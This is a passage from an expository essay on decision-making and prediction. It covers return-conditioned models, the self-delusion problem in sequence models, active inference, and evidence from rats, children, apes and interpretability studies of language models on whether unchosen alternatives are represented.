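The matching definition raises the average from 3 to 4.33, a gain of 44%. Russo proves that in a single choice the relative gain equals the squared ratio of the standard deviation of the acts' success rates to their mean, here (0.2 ÷ 0.3)² = 44%. The gain is almost zero when acts succeed about equally often. With success rates of 49.5% and 50.5%, one round of conditioning raises the average only from 50% to 50.005%, although always taking the better act would give 50.5%.

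A threshold can do better than the matching definition, as a threshold of 5 does here, because it separates the acts more sharply. But a threshold that is too high selects acts whose results vary widely. Russo finds the same pattern in a simulated choice among 100 acts. One act reliably yields about 0.9, while the others average 0.5 but often yield close to 0 or 1. Raising the threshold helps at first, then makes the policy worse than choosing at random.

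Text generation avoids part of the problem with luck because the word a language model selects is always the word added to the text. A model that exactly imitates the choices in successful answers therefore also reproduces the distribution of those answers. By contrast, a robot that copies the movements of a successful run may get a different result because the wind has changed.

By 2026, return-conditioned models were an established method with known limits. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* concludes that they find the best policy only in nearly deterministic environments or with a suitable target. In the first example, a target of 5 would work, but the engineer would have to know to set it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats stitching as the central limitation and covers several variants designed to reduce it. *Decision Titan* (2026) still describes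 the original Decision Transformer as learning competitive policies on a range of standard tests, without many of the instabilities of methods that estimate values.

### Mistaking one's own acts for evidence

The actions a sequence model generates become part of its input history. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that the model can then draw false conclusions from actions it chose at random. In the paper's example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it, and the model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results.

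Now the model chooses, with no information about where the prize is. It gives each box a probability of 0.5 and picks box 1 at random. In the records, whoever opened box 1 found a prize in it, so when the model conditions on its own choice, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being there. If it had picked box 2, it would have assigned probability 1 to the prize being in box 2.

The remedy is to treat generated acts as interventions. The model then ignores the link from the prize's location to the choice and keeps its even odds for the location:

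P(prize | do(box 1)) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

The model can still learn from what it sees when the box opens.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a choice among five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model starts by playing machine 3 and wins nothing. If it conditions on its choice, its credence that machine 3 is best rises from 20% to 60% before it sees the result, then falls to 33%. So it ends the round more confident in machine 3 than it started, despite losing. If it treats the choice as an intervention, the loss lowers its credence to about 8%. The model settled on a wrong machine in two of three 20-round runs with conditioning, but found the best machine in all three runs with interventions.

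Setting a target can cause the same error. If an engineer conditions the model on finding the prize, they have also chosen that target without knowing where the prize is, so the target carries no information about the prize's location.

An act can still be evidence for the agent that performs it. An embedded agent facing its copy has reason to expect matching acts, since both run the same program. The model with the boxes goes wrong because it treats the expert's record as evidence about its own acts, although the expert had information that the model lacks. An evidential decision theorist who described the model's situation correctly would also give the prize even odds.

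Intervening correctly requires a model that includes the hidden facts behind the expert's choices. Ortega and colleagues propose a way to train a network without writing that model down. After the network acts, an expert who knows the hidden facts shows what she would have done instead. Training raises the probability the network gives to her action, while the history continues with the network's own action. The expert must be available during training, because recorded demonstrations don't show what she would have done after the network made a different choice. The error is small in tasks where observations already reveal the hidden facts.

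### Preferences as expected observations

Active inference, a theory that comes from neuroscience, uses prediction for both perception and action. Lionel Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, sets out the mathematics. The agent can't see the state of the world, z, directly. It receives an observation x and adopts a belief q about z, and it chooses q to minimize the *variational free energy*:

F(q, x) = KL(q ‖ p(z | x)) − log p(x)

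Here p(z | x) is the belief that Bayes' rule would give after the observation. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from that belief. It is the sum of q(z) log[q(z) ÷ p(z | x)] over all states, and is zero only if the two are the same. The agent gave x probability p(x) before observing it, and −log p(x) is called the *surprise* of x.

Suppose a bear thinks a new berry patch has a 2/3 probability of being rich. It would smell no berries at a quarter of rich patches and three quarters of empty ones. When the bear smells no berries at this patch, Bayes' rule lowers its credence to 0.4, and the surprise is 0.88. If the bear kept its credence at 2/3, the KL term would be 0.14 and the free energy 1.02. Updating to 0.4 reduces the free energy to 0.88, the lowest possible value. Agents with limited computing power can restrict q to simple beliefs and look for the best one. Rearranging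 the formula lets them do so without adding up probabilities over every possible state.

To act, the agent also needs a *goal distribution* g, which gives high probability to observations it prefers. It scores each candidate policy π by its *expected free energy*:

EFE(π) = Σ E[−log g(x)] − Σ I(z; x), summed over future steps

A low score is good. The left-hand sum is the average surprise of the observations the agent expects under π, measured against g instead of its own predictions. I(z; x) is the *mutual information* between the hidden state and the observation, or how much the agent expects the observation to change its belief about the state.

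Suppose the bear's goal distribution assigns probability 0.9 to berries, 0.09 to no berries and 0.01 to darkness. The bear can stay in its dark cave, visit its usual patch or visit a new one. It finds berries at the usual patch half the time, and at the new patch if and only if that patch is rich. The hidden state is whether the new patch is rich.

| Policy | Expected observations | Surprise against g | Information | Expected free energy |
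|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the cave | Darkness, 1 | 4.61 | 0 | 4.61 |
| Usual patch | Berries, 0.5; none, 0.5 | 1.26 | 0 | 1.26 |
| New patch | Berries, 0.4; none, 0.6 | 1.49 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

The bear goes to the new patch, although it is less likely to find berries there, because it will learn whether the patch is rich. An agent that maximized expected utility would value this information only for its use in later choices. In Lionel Levine's account, valuing it directly is a substitute for planning those choices that takes less computation. This can also lead to bad choices, since a bear following the formula would go to the new patch even on the last day of the season, when it could no longer use what it learned.

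Like the planner on Ana's phone, the bear's model has to evaluate courses of action that the bear won't take, in this case going to the cave or the usual patch. Scoring several policies therefore reintroduces options into a predictive theory.

The average also uses the real probabilities of chance events, as in Sergey Levine's correction. If log g equals the payoff minus a constant and neither act is informative, the safe act from the first example scores better than the gamble by 4.

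### The dark room

Critics of the theory object that an agent that avoids surprise should stay in a dark, quiet room, where nothing would surprise it. The objection is valid against a simpler theory, in which the agent measures surprise by its own predictions. The bear is certain its cave will be dark, so under that theory the cave's expected surprise would be 0, compared with 0.69 at the usual patch and 0.67 at the new one.

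Lionel Levine gives the two standard replies, that the goal distribution makes darkness surprising and that the information term rewards exploration. Based on the figures, the goal distribution seems to matter more, because without it, subtracting the information would only bring the new patch down to 0, the same as the cave.

A critic can then ask why g should give darkness a low probability. For animals, evolution is a plausible answer, because bears content to sit in the dark would have starved. For a machine, the designer has to choose g. Either way, the reason the agent leaves the room comes from outside the principle of avoiding surprise.

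### Whether predictions can replace desires

On this theory, a goal is "a prediction the agent works to make true". This suggests a complete account of action might need only two kinds of prediction and no desires. The main objection is that predictions should change with the evidence. After a month without berries, the bear should expect to find fewer. If g changed in the same way, the bear would come to treat an empty patch as normal and lose its reason to search. So g has to stay fixed despite the evidence, which makes it more like a desire than a forecast.

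A defender can answer that the formula already separates expectations from preferences. Evidence revises what the bear expects under each policy but doesn't change g, which represents its preferences. Writing both as probabilities lets the agent weigh preferences and information on one scale. In the example, the two patches would tie if g made berries about 840 times as probable as no berries. A bear with a stronger preference would go to its usual patch.

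This answer is sound, but it also supports the critic. Lionel Levine shows that any bounded utility over observations can be written as log g plus a constant. The number 840 then describes how strongly the bear wants berries, and a scientist would have to infer it from the bear's behavior, as an economist infers utilities from choices. The theory changes how we write desires down and adds a direct value for information, but it still needs something that functions as a desire.

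Some defenders may want to explain g as a product of the agent's own activity. In *Architects of Our Own Experience*, Evans (2024) combines Ismael's account of free will with predictive processing, the broader view of the brain as a predictor, and argues that people are most fully free when they deliberately modify their own cognitive processes. A person could then change her preferences as well as act on them, but she would need some preference to guide the change.

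The theory also restricts what an agent can want, because g covers only observations. A mother who wants her son to be safe would not be satisfied by sending herself reassuring messages. But if her goal distribution covered only messages, these would satisfy it as well as real ones. A defender of the theory can instead define g over states of the world, which makes the son's safety the goal. But then the mother's preference is no longer an expected observation, and she may never find out whether it was satisfied.

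## Evidence of alternative futures in brains and language models

In active inference, the bear's model scores trips that the bear never makes, but the equations don't show that real animals do this. Neuroscientists have therefore looked for representations of unchosen paths in the brains of rats, psychologists have looked for signs of them in the behavior of children and apes, and AI researchers have begun to look for them inside language models.

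### What a correct turn leaves open

A rat comes to a junction, turns left and finds food. It's tempting to say that the rat considered both arms. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, a single-author preprint about language models, separates three claims that this could mean:

- *Content*: before the turn, the rat's brain carries information about what lies down the right arm.
- *Computation*: the brain constructs or organizes that information while the rat is choosing.
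- *Guidance*: the information helps to cause the turn.

A rat's correct turn in a maze doesn't establish that its brain represented any alternative futures. A rat that has found food on the left fifty times may turn left from habit, as a program might look up its move in a table, without representing the right arm.

A more flexible rat could represent future places without computing the routes to them as it chooses. It might store a *successor representation*, a record of how often each turn has led to each later place. Suppose a left turn has led to feeder 1 on 90% of occasions and a right turn to feeder 2 on 90%. If the feeders give 1 and 3 pellets, left is worth 0.9 and right is worth 2.7. If the rat then learns that feeder 2 is empty, the value of turning right drops to 0 and the rat goes left at the next junction. It adapts immediately by multiplying the stored frequencies by the new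 pellet counts, without simulating either route.

Information can also be present without guiding behavior. Ana might picture the whole drive to work but go to the station out of habit. Researchers often look for content in an artificial network with a *probe*, a small model trained to read some property from the network's internal activity. A probe can find information that the network never uses for its task.

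Computation and guidance both require content, because a brain must carry information about the right arm of a maze at some point in order to construct or use it. But computation and guidance don't require each other. Stored information can guide a turn without being computed again, and a rat can work out a route that has no effect on its choice. The most direct test of guidance is to change the representation and see whether the choice changes. That is hard to do in a living brain, and most of the animal evidence comes from recordings.

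### Sweeps ahead of a pausing rat

The recordings rely on *place cells*, neurons in the hippocampus (a brain region involved in memory and navigation) that each fire mostly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings. Researchers who record many place cells at once can use a decoder to estimate the rat's location from the firing alone. Suppose a cell fires six times as often in the left arm as in the right. If it fires once during a very short interval, a decoder that started with even odds now gives the left arm odds of about 6 to 1. Other cells sharpen the estimate. When the decoder points to the left arm while the rat is still at the junction, the cells represent somewhere other than the rat's current location.

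In *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, Johnson and Redish (2007) recorded neural activity in CA3, a part of the hippocampus, as rats ran mazes built from T-shaped junctions. Rats sometimes stop at a junction and look one way and then the other, which psychologists call *vicarious trial and error*. As the rats made their decisions, the location decoded from this activity swept ahead of them, first down one path and then down the other. A 2008 blog post about the paper describes one sweep that is clearest between 120 and 280 milliseconds.

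Together, the cells represented a single location at each moment, so the sweeps weren't just noise spread over the maze. The sweeps also ran ahead of the rat more often than behind it, which counts against the cells replaying the route it had just taken. They are good evidence of content, since the rat then took at most one of the two paths they followed. Their timing also suggests computation, because they happened while the rat was deciding.

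### Alternation at a run

Earlier recordings had found such activity only about once a second or less, and only while rats scanned with their heads or stood still. An animal that is hunting or escaping has to choose much faster. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020) therefore studied running rats in *Constant Sub-second Cycling between Representations of Possible Futures in the Hippocampus*. Twelve rats ran at around 50 centimeters a second up a central arm that split into left and right arms. To choose correctly, they had to alternate between the two without any external cue. The analysis covered 1,756 cells.

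Cells representing the left arm could alternate with cells representing the right arm, with one arm represented in each cycle of the *theta rhythm*, a wave of electrical activity that runs at about 8 cycles a second in a moving rat. The researchers counted a period as alternation if the decoded arm switched back and forth over at least four successive cycles.

Some alternation will occur by chance. If each cycle represented left or right at random with equal probability, a series of four cycles would alternate perfectly 1 time in 8. Kay and colleagues therefore shuffled the order of the cycles 10,000 times and compared the shuffled data with the real recordings. The amount of alternation in the real recordings was unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0034). They also tested each of the 141 alternating periods against shuffles of its own recording session, and 93 were significant at the usual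 5% level. The alternation often occurred while the rats were running fast and not scanning with their heads.

During the second half of a cycle, the cells were more likely to represent an arm the rat hadn't reached yet, and this was equally true of the arm it later chose and the one it didn't. Within a cycle, the cells tended to represent the rat's present location first and then a possible location, which could differ from cycle to cycle.

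If this activity serves the choice, it should be stronger before the junction than after it. Kay and colleagues scored each cell from −1, for firing on adjacent cycles, to 1, for firing on every other cycle. In CA3, the median score was 0.05 when the rats were approaching the junction and −0.16 when they were returning along the same arm after the choice. Two neighboring regions showed the same pattern. This difference is better evidence that the alternation is related to the choice than the alternation alone, although what lay ahead of the rats also differed between the two directions.

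### Whether the rat uses it

Kay and colleagues found that the decoded activity did not reliably predict which arm the rat would take. The rat may still use this activity, just as the planner on Ana's phone needs the collection of reachable states even though that collection doesn't indicate which act the planner will return. If the cells supply candidates for some other part of the brain to compare, they should represent both arms whichever one the rat chooses.

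Slower activity does carry information about the choice. *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* reports that more than a third of cells in another part of the rat hippocampus, CA1, fired much more on trips to one side than the other. A decoder could identify the current choice well above chance from activity in either the hippocampus or the prefrontal cortex, even while the rat was still on the stem that both routes share. This doesn't prove that the activity guides the choice, because the decision might be made elsewhere and then relayed to these cells.

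Another of Kay and colleagues' results makes it harder to interpret the cells' activity as a list of options. The cells also alternated between representing the rat's direction of travel and the opposite direction, though a rat running towards a fork has little reason to consider turning back. Kay told Nautilus, in *In Brain Waves, Scientists See Neurons Juggle Possible Futures*, that this argues against the idea that the hippocampus simply predicts what the animal will meet next. *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* concludes more broadly that the cells represent possibilities in general, and don't just shift actual experience forwards or backwards in time. If so, some of the represented possibilities may be options and others may be unrelated to the choice.

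Kay and colleagues only raise the possibility that such activity drives decisions. An experimenter could test this by disrupting only the cycles that represent the right arm. If these cycles guide the choice, the rat should misjudge the right arm in particular, and the same disruption at other times should impair its choice less. In *Skipping ahead*, Robinson and Brandon (2021) report that the prefrontal cortex also represents future paths on alternating cycles, and they predict that one brain circuit is essential for keeping the paths apart in time. An experimenter could also silence that circuit. If this blurred the paths together and the rats then chose worse, that would be evidence that the activity guides choice, provided the rats could still walk, see and remember normally.

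### One simulated outcome or two possible ones

A rat might use both representations without ever treating them as alternatives. The cells represent one arm in each cycle, and no known feature of their firing marks that arm as only a possible destination. *Thinking about possibilities*, an overview, concludes from such findings that even relatively simple mammalian brains support "at least basic dual representations" of alternatives, but a skeptic could describe the same recordings as single simulations in quick succession.

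The philosopher Brian Leahy and the psychologist Susan Carey made this distinction precise in *The Acquisition of Modal Concepts* (2020). An agent with a *minimal* representation of possibility simulates one outcome and treats it as what will happen. An agent with a *modal* representation marks each outcome as possible, so it can consider two incompatible outcomes without believing that either will happen.

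Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf published a simple test in *Children's and Apes' Preparatory Responses to Two Mutually Exclusive Possibilities* (2016). An experimenter drops an item into the top of a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, and the participant tries to catch it as it falls from one of the two bottom openings. A participant who simulates only one outcome will put a hand under one opening, while one who regards both outcomes as possible should cover both openings.

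Redshaw and Suddendorf tested 90 children aged two to four, as well as eight chimpanzees and orangutans. On the first trial, none of the youngest children covered both openings, whereas most of the four-year-olds did. The apes gave no sign of preparing for both outcomes. The first trial matters most because over many trials a child could learn that using both hands always works, without thinking about where the item might go.

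Covering both openings is better evidence than a correct turn in a maze, because the child prepares at once for two outcomes that require different hand positions. The behavior is therefore evidence about how the child's representation guides action as well as what it represents. Failure to cover both openings is less informative, because a two-year-old might understand that the item could come out on either side and still not think of using both hands.

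The task also tests how children represent predicted futures rather than practical openness. The item may fall to the left or right exit, but the child doesn't control which, just as Ana doesn't control whether her train is delayed. The child's options are to cover one opening or two. A child who fails might still be able to compare the results of her own acts, if she thought each act had only one result.

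Leahy, Carey and other colleagues tested the minimal account more directly in *Minimal representations of possibility at age 3* (2022). An experimenter hides one prize in a single container and another prize in one of a pair of containers. The child may take one container and keep whatever is in it. Only the single container is sure to hold a prize. In another version, the child throws one container away and keeps the contents of the rest, so she should throw away one of the pair. Three ways of thinking about the pair lead to different behavior:

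| What the child does with the pair | Takes the single container | Throws away one of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Treats each as possibly holding the prize | Always | Always |
| Imagines the prize in one of them and treats that as fact | Half the time | Always |
| Guesses among all three containers | A third of the time | Two thirds of the time |

Three-year-olds took the single container only about half the time, but when asked to throw one away they mostly chose from the pair. This fits the middle row. A child who assumes the prize is in one particular member of the pair would find that container and the single one equally good to take, and the other member of the pair safe to throw away. Leahy and colleagues leave open whether three-year-olds lack the concept of "might" or have it but can't apply it in these games.

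Later evidence on apes is more favorable than the forked-tube results. In *Chimpanzees prepare for alternative possible outcomes* (2023), Jan Engelmann and colleagues gave chimpanzees two pieces of food that a human competitor might steal. In one condition the chimpanzees could tell which piece the human would go for, and in the other it could be either. The same chimpanzees were significantly more likely to protect both pieces when either was at risk, so a general habit of guarding everything can't fully explain their behavior. But they may have seen two separate threats without grasping that only one theft would happen. The forked-tube task has the same problem, since a child can treat each opening as a place where things come out.

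### Unused answers in a language model

Researchers can record every internal value in a language model and change any of them, which no one can do in a rat's brain. In a typical model, the prompt determines all internal activity up to the point where the model assigns probabilities to the next word. A probe can therefore find information about an unchosen path only if the prompt already implied it. The open question is whether and how the network uses that information.

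Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small models to find paths through graphs. Each prompt lists the links of a graph in random order, and the model writes a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. Every graph has two correct paths and an incorrect decoy path, and no two of these paths share an intermediate point. When the model writes one correct path, it could have written the other instead.

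The researchers measured how much the model's activity on the prompt reveals about that unused path:

1. They compressed the activity, across all positions in the prompt and all layers but the last, into one of a limited set of codes.
2. They compressed each written-out path into a code in the same way.
3. They counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and calculated the mutual information between them.
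4. They divided the result for the unused correct path by the result for the decoy.

A ratio above 1 means that the activity carries more information about the unused correct path than about the decoy. They compared ordinary training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), with training to predict several tokens ahead:

| Training | Path length, with start and goal | Information ratio | Correct answers |
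|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 4 points | 7.60 | 92% |
| Several tokens | 4 points | 6.29 | 88% |
| Next token | 6 points | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens | 6 points | 1.82 | 85% |

The decoy makes this good evidence of content, because a model that had stored only the list of links would not be expected to carry more information about one unused path than another. The advantage shrinks greatly on the longer paths, even though the researchers looked only at graphs the model had solved.

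The two paths are equally good, so the model doesn't need to compare them. It might work backwards from the goal, marking the points that lead there on both correct paths before following one of them. It would then represent the unused path as a by-product of finding any path. This explanation fits Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' finding that, on the short paths, activity on the prompt carried more information about the second intermediate point than about the first.

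The task also affects how far ahead the internal activity carries information about upcoming choices. In models trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, this information had fallen to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token. The researchers use these measures to compare settings, not as a direct measure of planning. The main experiments don't change the internal activity, so they can't show whether information about the unused path affects what the model writes.

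### Changing a planned rhyme

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did make such changes when they studied how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They broke the model's activity down into *features*, patterns that tend to correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced how some features activate others.

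The opening line of the couplet was about a carrot and ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the following line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. The model normally went on to write a line ending in "rabbit". The researchers then intervened at the line break:

- When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit".
- When they suppressed it and added a feature for "green", the model wrote a different line that ended in "green", although this doesn't rhyme.

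Both changes altered the last word of the line and the words leading up to it, so the model had been using the planned ending to choose those earlier words. The recordings from rats and the path-finding models don't provide such evidence of guidance.

Suppressing "rabbit" gives stronger evidence than adding "green" that the model normally represents several possible endings. The suppression exposed an alternative that was already active and could replace "rabbit", whereas adding "green" shows only that the model can steer towards an ending that someone inserts.

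The experiment is weaker evidence that the model compares the two words. "Rabbit" and "habit" may both become active because they rhyme with "grab it", with the stronger one winning. To show that the model weighs them as a planner weighs plans, researchers would have to find that it works out something about the line each word would produce, such as whether it makes sense after a line about a carrot, and that this affects which word wins. The features also come from a simplified replacement for the original network. Lindsey and colleagues report that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so a clear case like this may not be typical.

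### A null result

Sion looked for a representation of the unchosen path in Gemma-4-31B, a general-purpose model, and didn't find one. Each prompt described a small graph in which actions A and B led along separate branches to rewards, and the model answered with one letter. It chose correctly in 48 of 60 graphs that were four steps deep, compared with about 30 expected from guessing.

Sion recorded the model's activity immediately before the answer and trained a probe to identify a particular state on the branch that the model was about to reject. The target was originally the last state on that branch, but in all 300 pilot graphs this state also had the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a probe could have succeeded by finding the smallest number. Sion therefore moved the target to the state two steps along the branch, which the probe had to pick out of six candidates.

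The graphs came in pairs that differed on the rejected branch but had the same best action, and the probe got credit for a pair only if it was right about both graphs. Independent guesses, each with a 1/6 chance of being right, would score about 0.028. Sion fixed the method in advance and ran it once on 293 new pairs, where the probe scored 0.020. A simple baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's answer, but none of the model's internal activity, scored 0.195.

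Follow-up tests showed that the probe was at fault, so its failure to identify the rejected branch doesn't show that the model had no accessible representation of it. The probe couldn't identify even states on the chosen branch whose names appeared in the prompt. It represented each candidate by the model's stored vector for the name, out of context, and the names were arbitrary labels. When Sion instead used the model's activity at the point where it read each name in the prompt, a revised probe identified the rejected state in both members of about 69% of pairs.

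### Reconstruction by elimination

In this task, good decoding of the unchosen path can't show that the model represents it separately from the chosen one. Each graph has exactly two states at the second step, one on each branch, so once a decoder has identified the chosen state, the other must be the rejected one. Sion built a decoder that worked this way. It was right about both states in 82% of pairs, beating the probe that looked for the rejected state directly.

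Sion repaired the design by giving the rejected branch its own fork, where one continuation leads to a reward and the other to a dead end of equal length. In the paired graph, the two continuations swap roles, while the chosen branch, the best action and the list of names stay the same. The prompt mentions both continuations before the first line that differs between the graphs, so the model's activity at those names is bitwise identical in both. A decoder that uses only this activity and the model's choice must therefore give the same answer for both graphs, which is right for one and wrong for the other, so its accuracy can't exceed 50%.

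Sion also had to correct the definition of chance. The original plan was to count pairs in which both answers were right and to treat 25% as chance. But a decoder that always gives opposite answers for the two graphs, and assigns them at random, gets both right half the time and both wrong half the time, so it scores 50%. In simulations of this case, the planned test gave a false positive every time. Sion replaced the measure with accuracy on single graphs, for which such a decoder also scores 50% and chance is 50%.

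On the repaired test, the probe had to pass some controls before its result on the rejected branch could count:

| What the probe had to identify | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| The first state on the chosen branch (control) | 0.886 | 0.083 |
| The continuation of the chosen branch (control) | 0.756 | 0.5 |
| The continuation of the rejected branch | 0.521 | 0.5 |

A score of 0.521 is consistent with guessing (p = 0.18). The instrument that produced it can detect comparable information about the chosen branch, unlike the one used in the original failure.

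### Why the null doesn't show absence

The probe could still have missed a small effect, since its descriptive 95% interval runs from 0.480 to 0.557. Sion estimated that a further test with 600 sets of graphs would detect a real advantage of about two percentage points only about 35% of the time, and decided not to run one. The experiment also used only one kind of probe, at one position just before the answer, in one model.

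Accuracy on the rejected branch rose to 0.703 when the lines that differ between the paired graphs came before the names of the two continuations. In this order, the activity at the names can also differ between the graphs, but decoders without access to the final position reached at most 0.517. A probe that combined the final activity with the activity at the names could therefore recover some information about the rejected continuation. Sion made these comparisons after seeing the data, so they need a new test.

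This also makes the result easier to reconcile with the path-finding study. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues studied models trained specifically to find paths, used activity from the whole prompt, and examined an unused path that was a correct answer. Sion studied a general-purpose model, concentrated on the final position, and examined an inferior path. A network could compute the structure of both branches while processing the prompt and pass only the information required for the answer to the final position.

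To choose between A and B, the model has to identify which branch has the larger reward, but it doesn't have to retain which of two states leads to the reward on the losing branch. In Sion's earlier exploratory tests, a simple probe could read the difference between the rewards from the model's activity with a score of about 0.93. The model may therefore retain the result of the comparison until it answers, even if it doesn't retain the rejected path, just as Ana may remember that driving takes ten minutes longer after she has stopped thinking about the ring road. This result doesn't show that the model computed the difference by simulating both branches, since it could also have worked backwards from the rewards in the prompt.

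Sion didn't test guidance, but the gap would be a good place to start. Suppose A yields 5 and B yields 3. An experimenter could alter the model's activity so that it represents B as yielding 7, without changing the prompt. In a similar experiment, researchers edited the internal representation of the board in a model trained on Othello, which changed the moves it predicted. If the model switched to B, and equally large changes to unrelated activity didn't change its answer, then its representation of the rejected branch would be helping to cause its choice.
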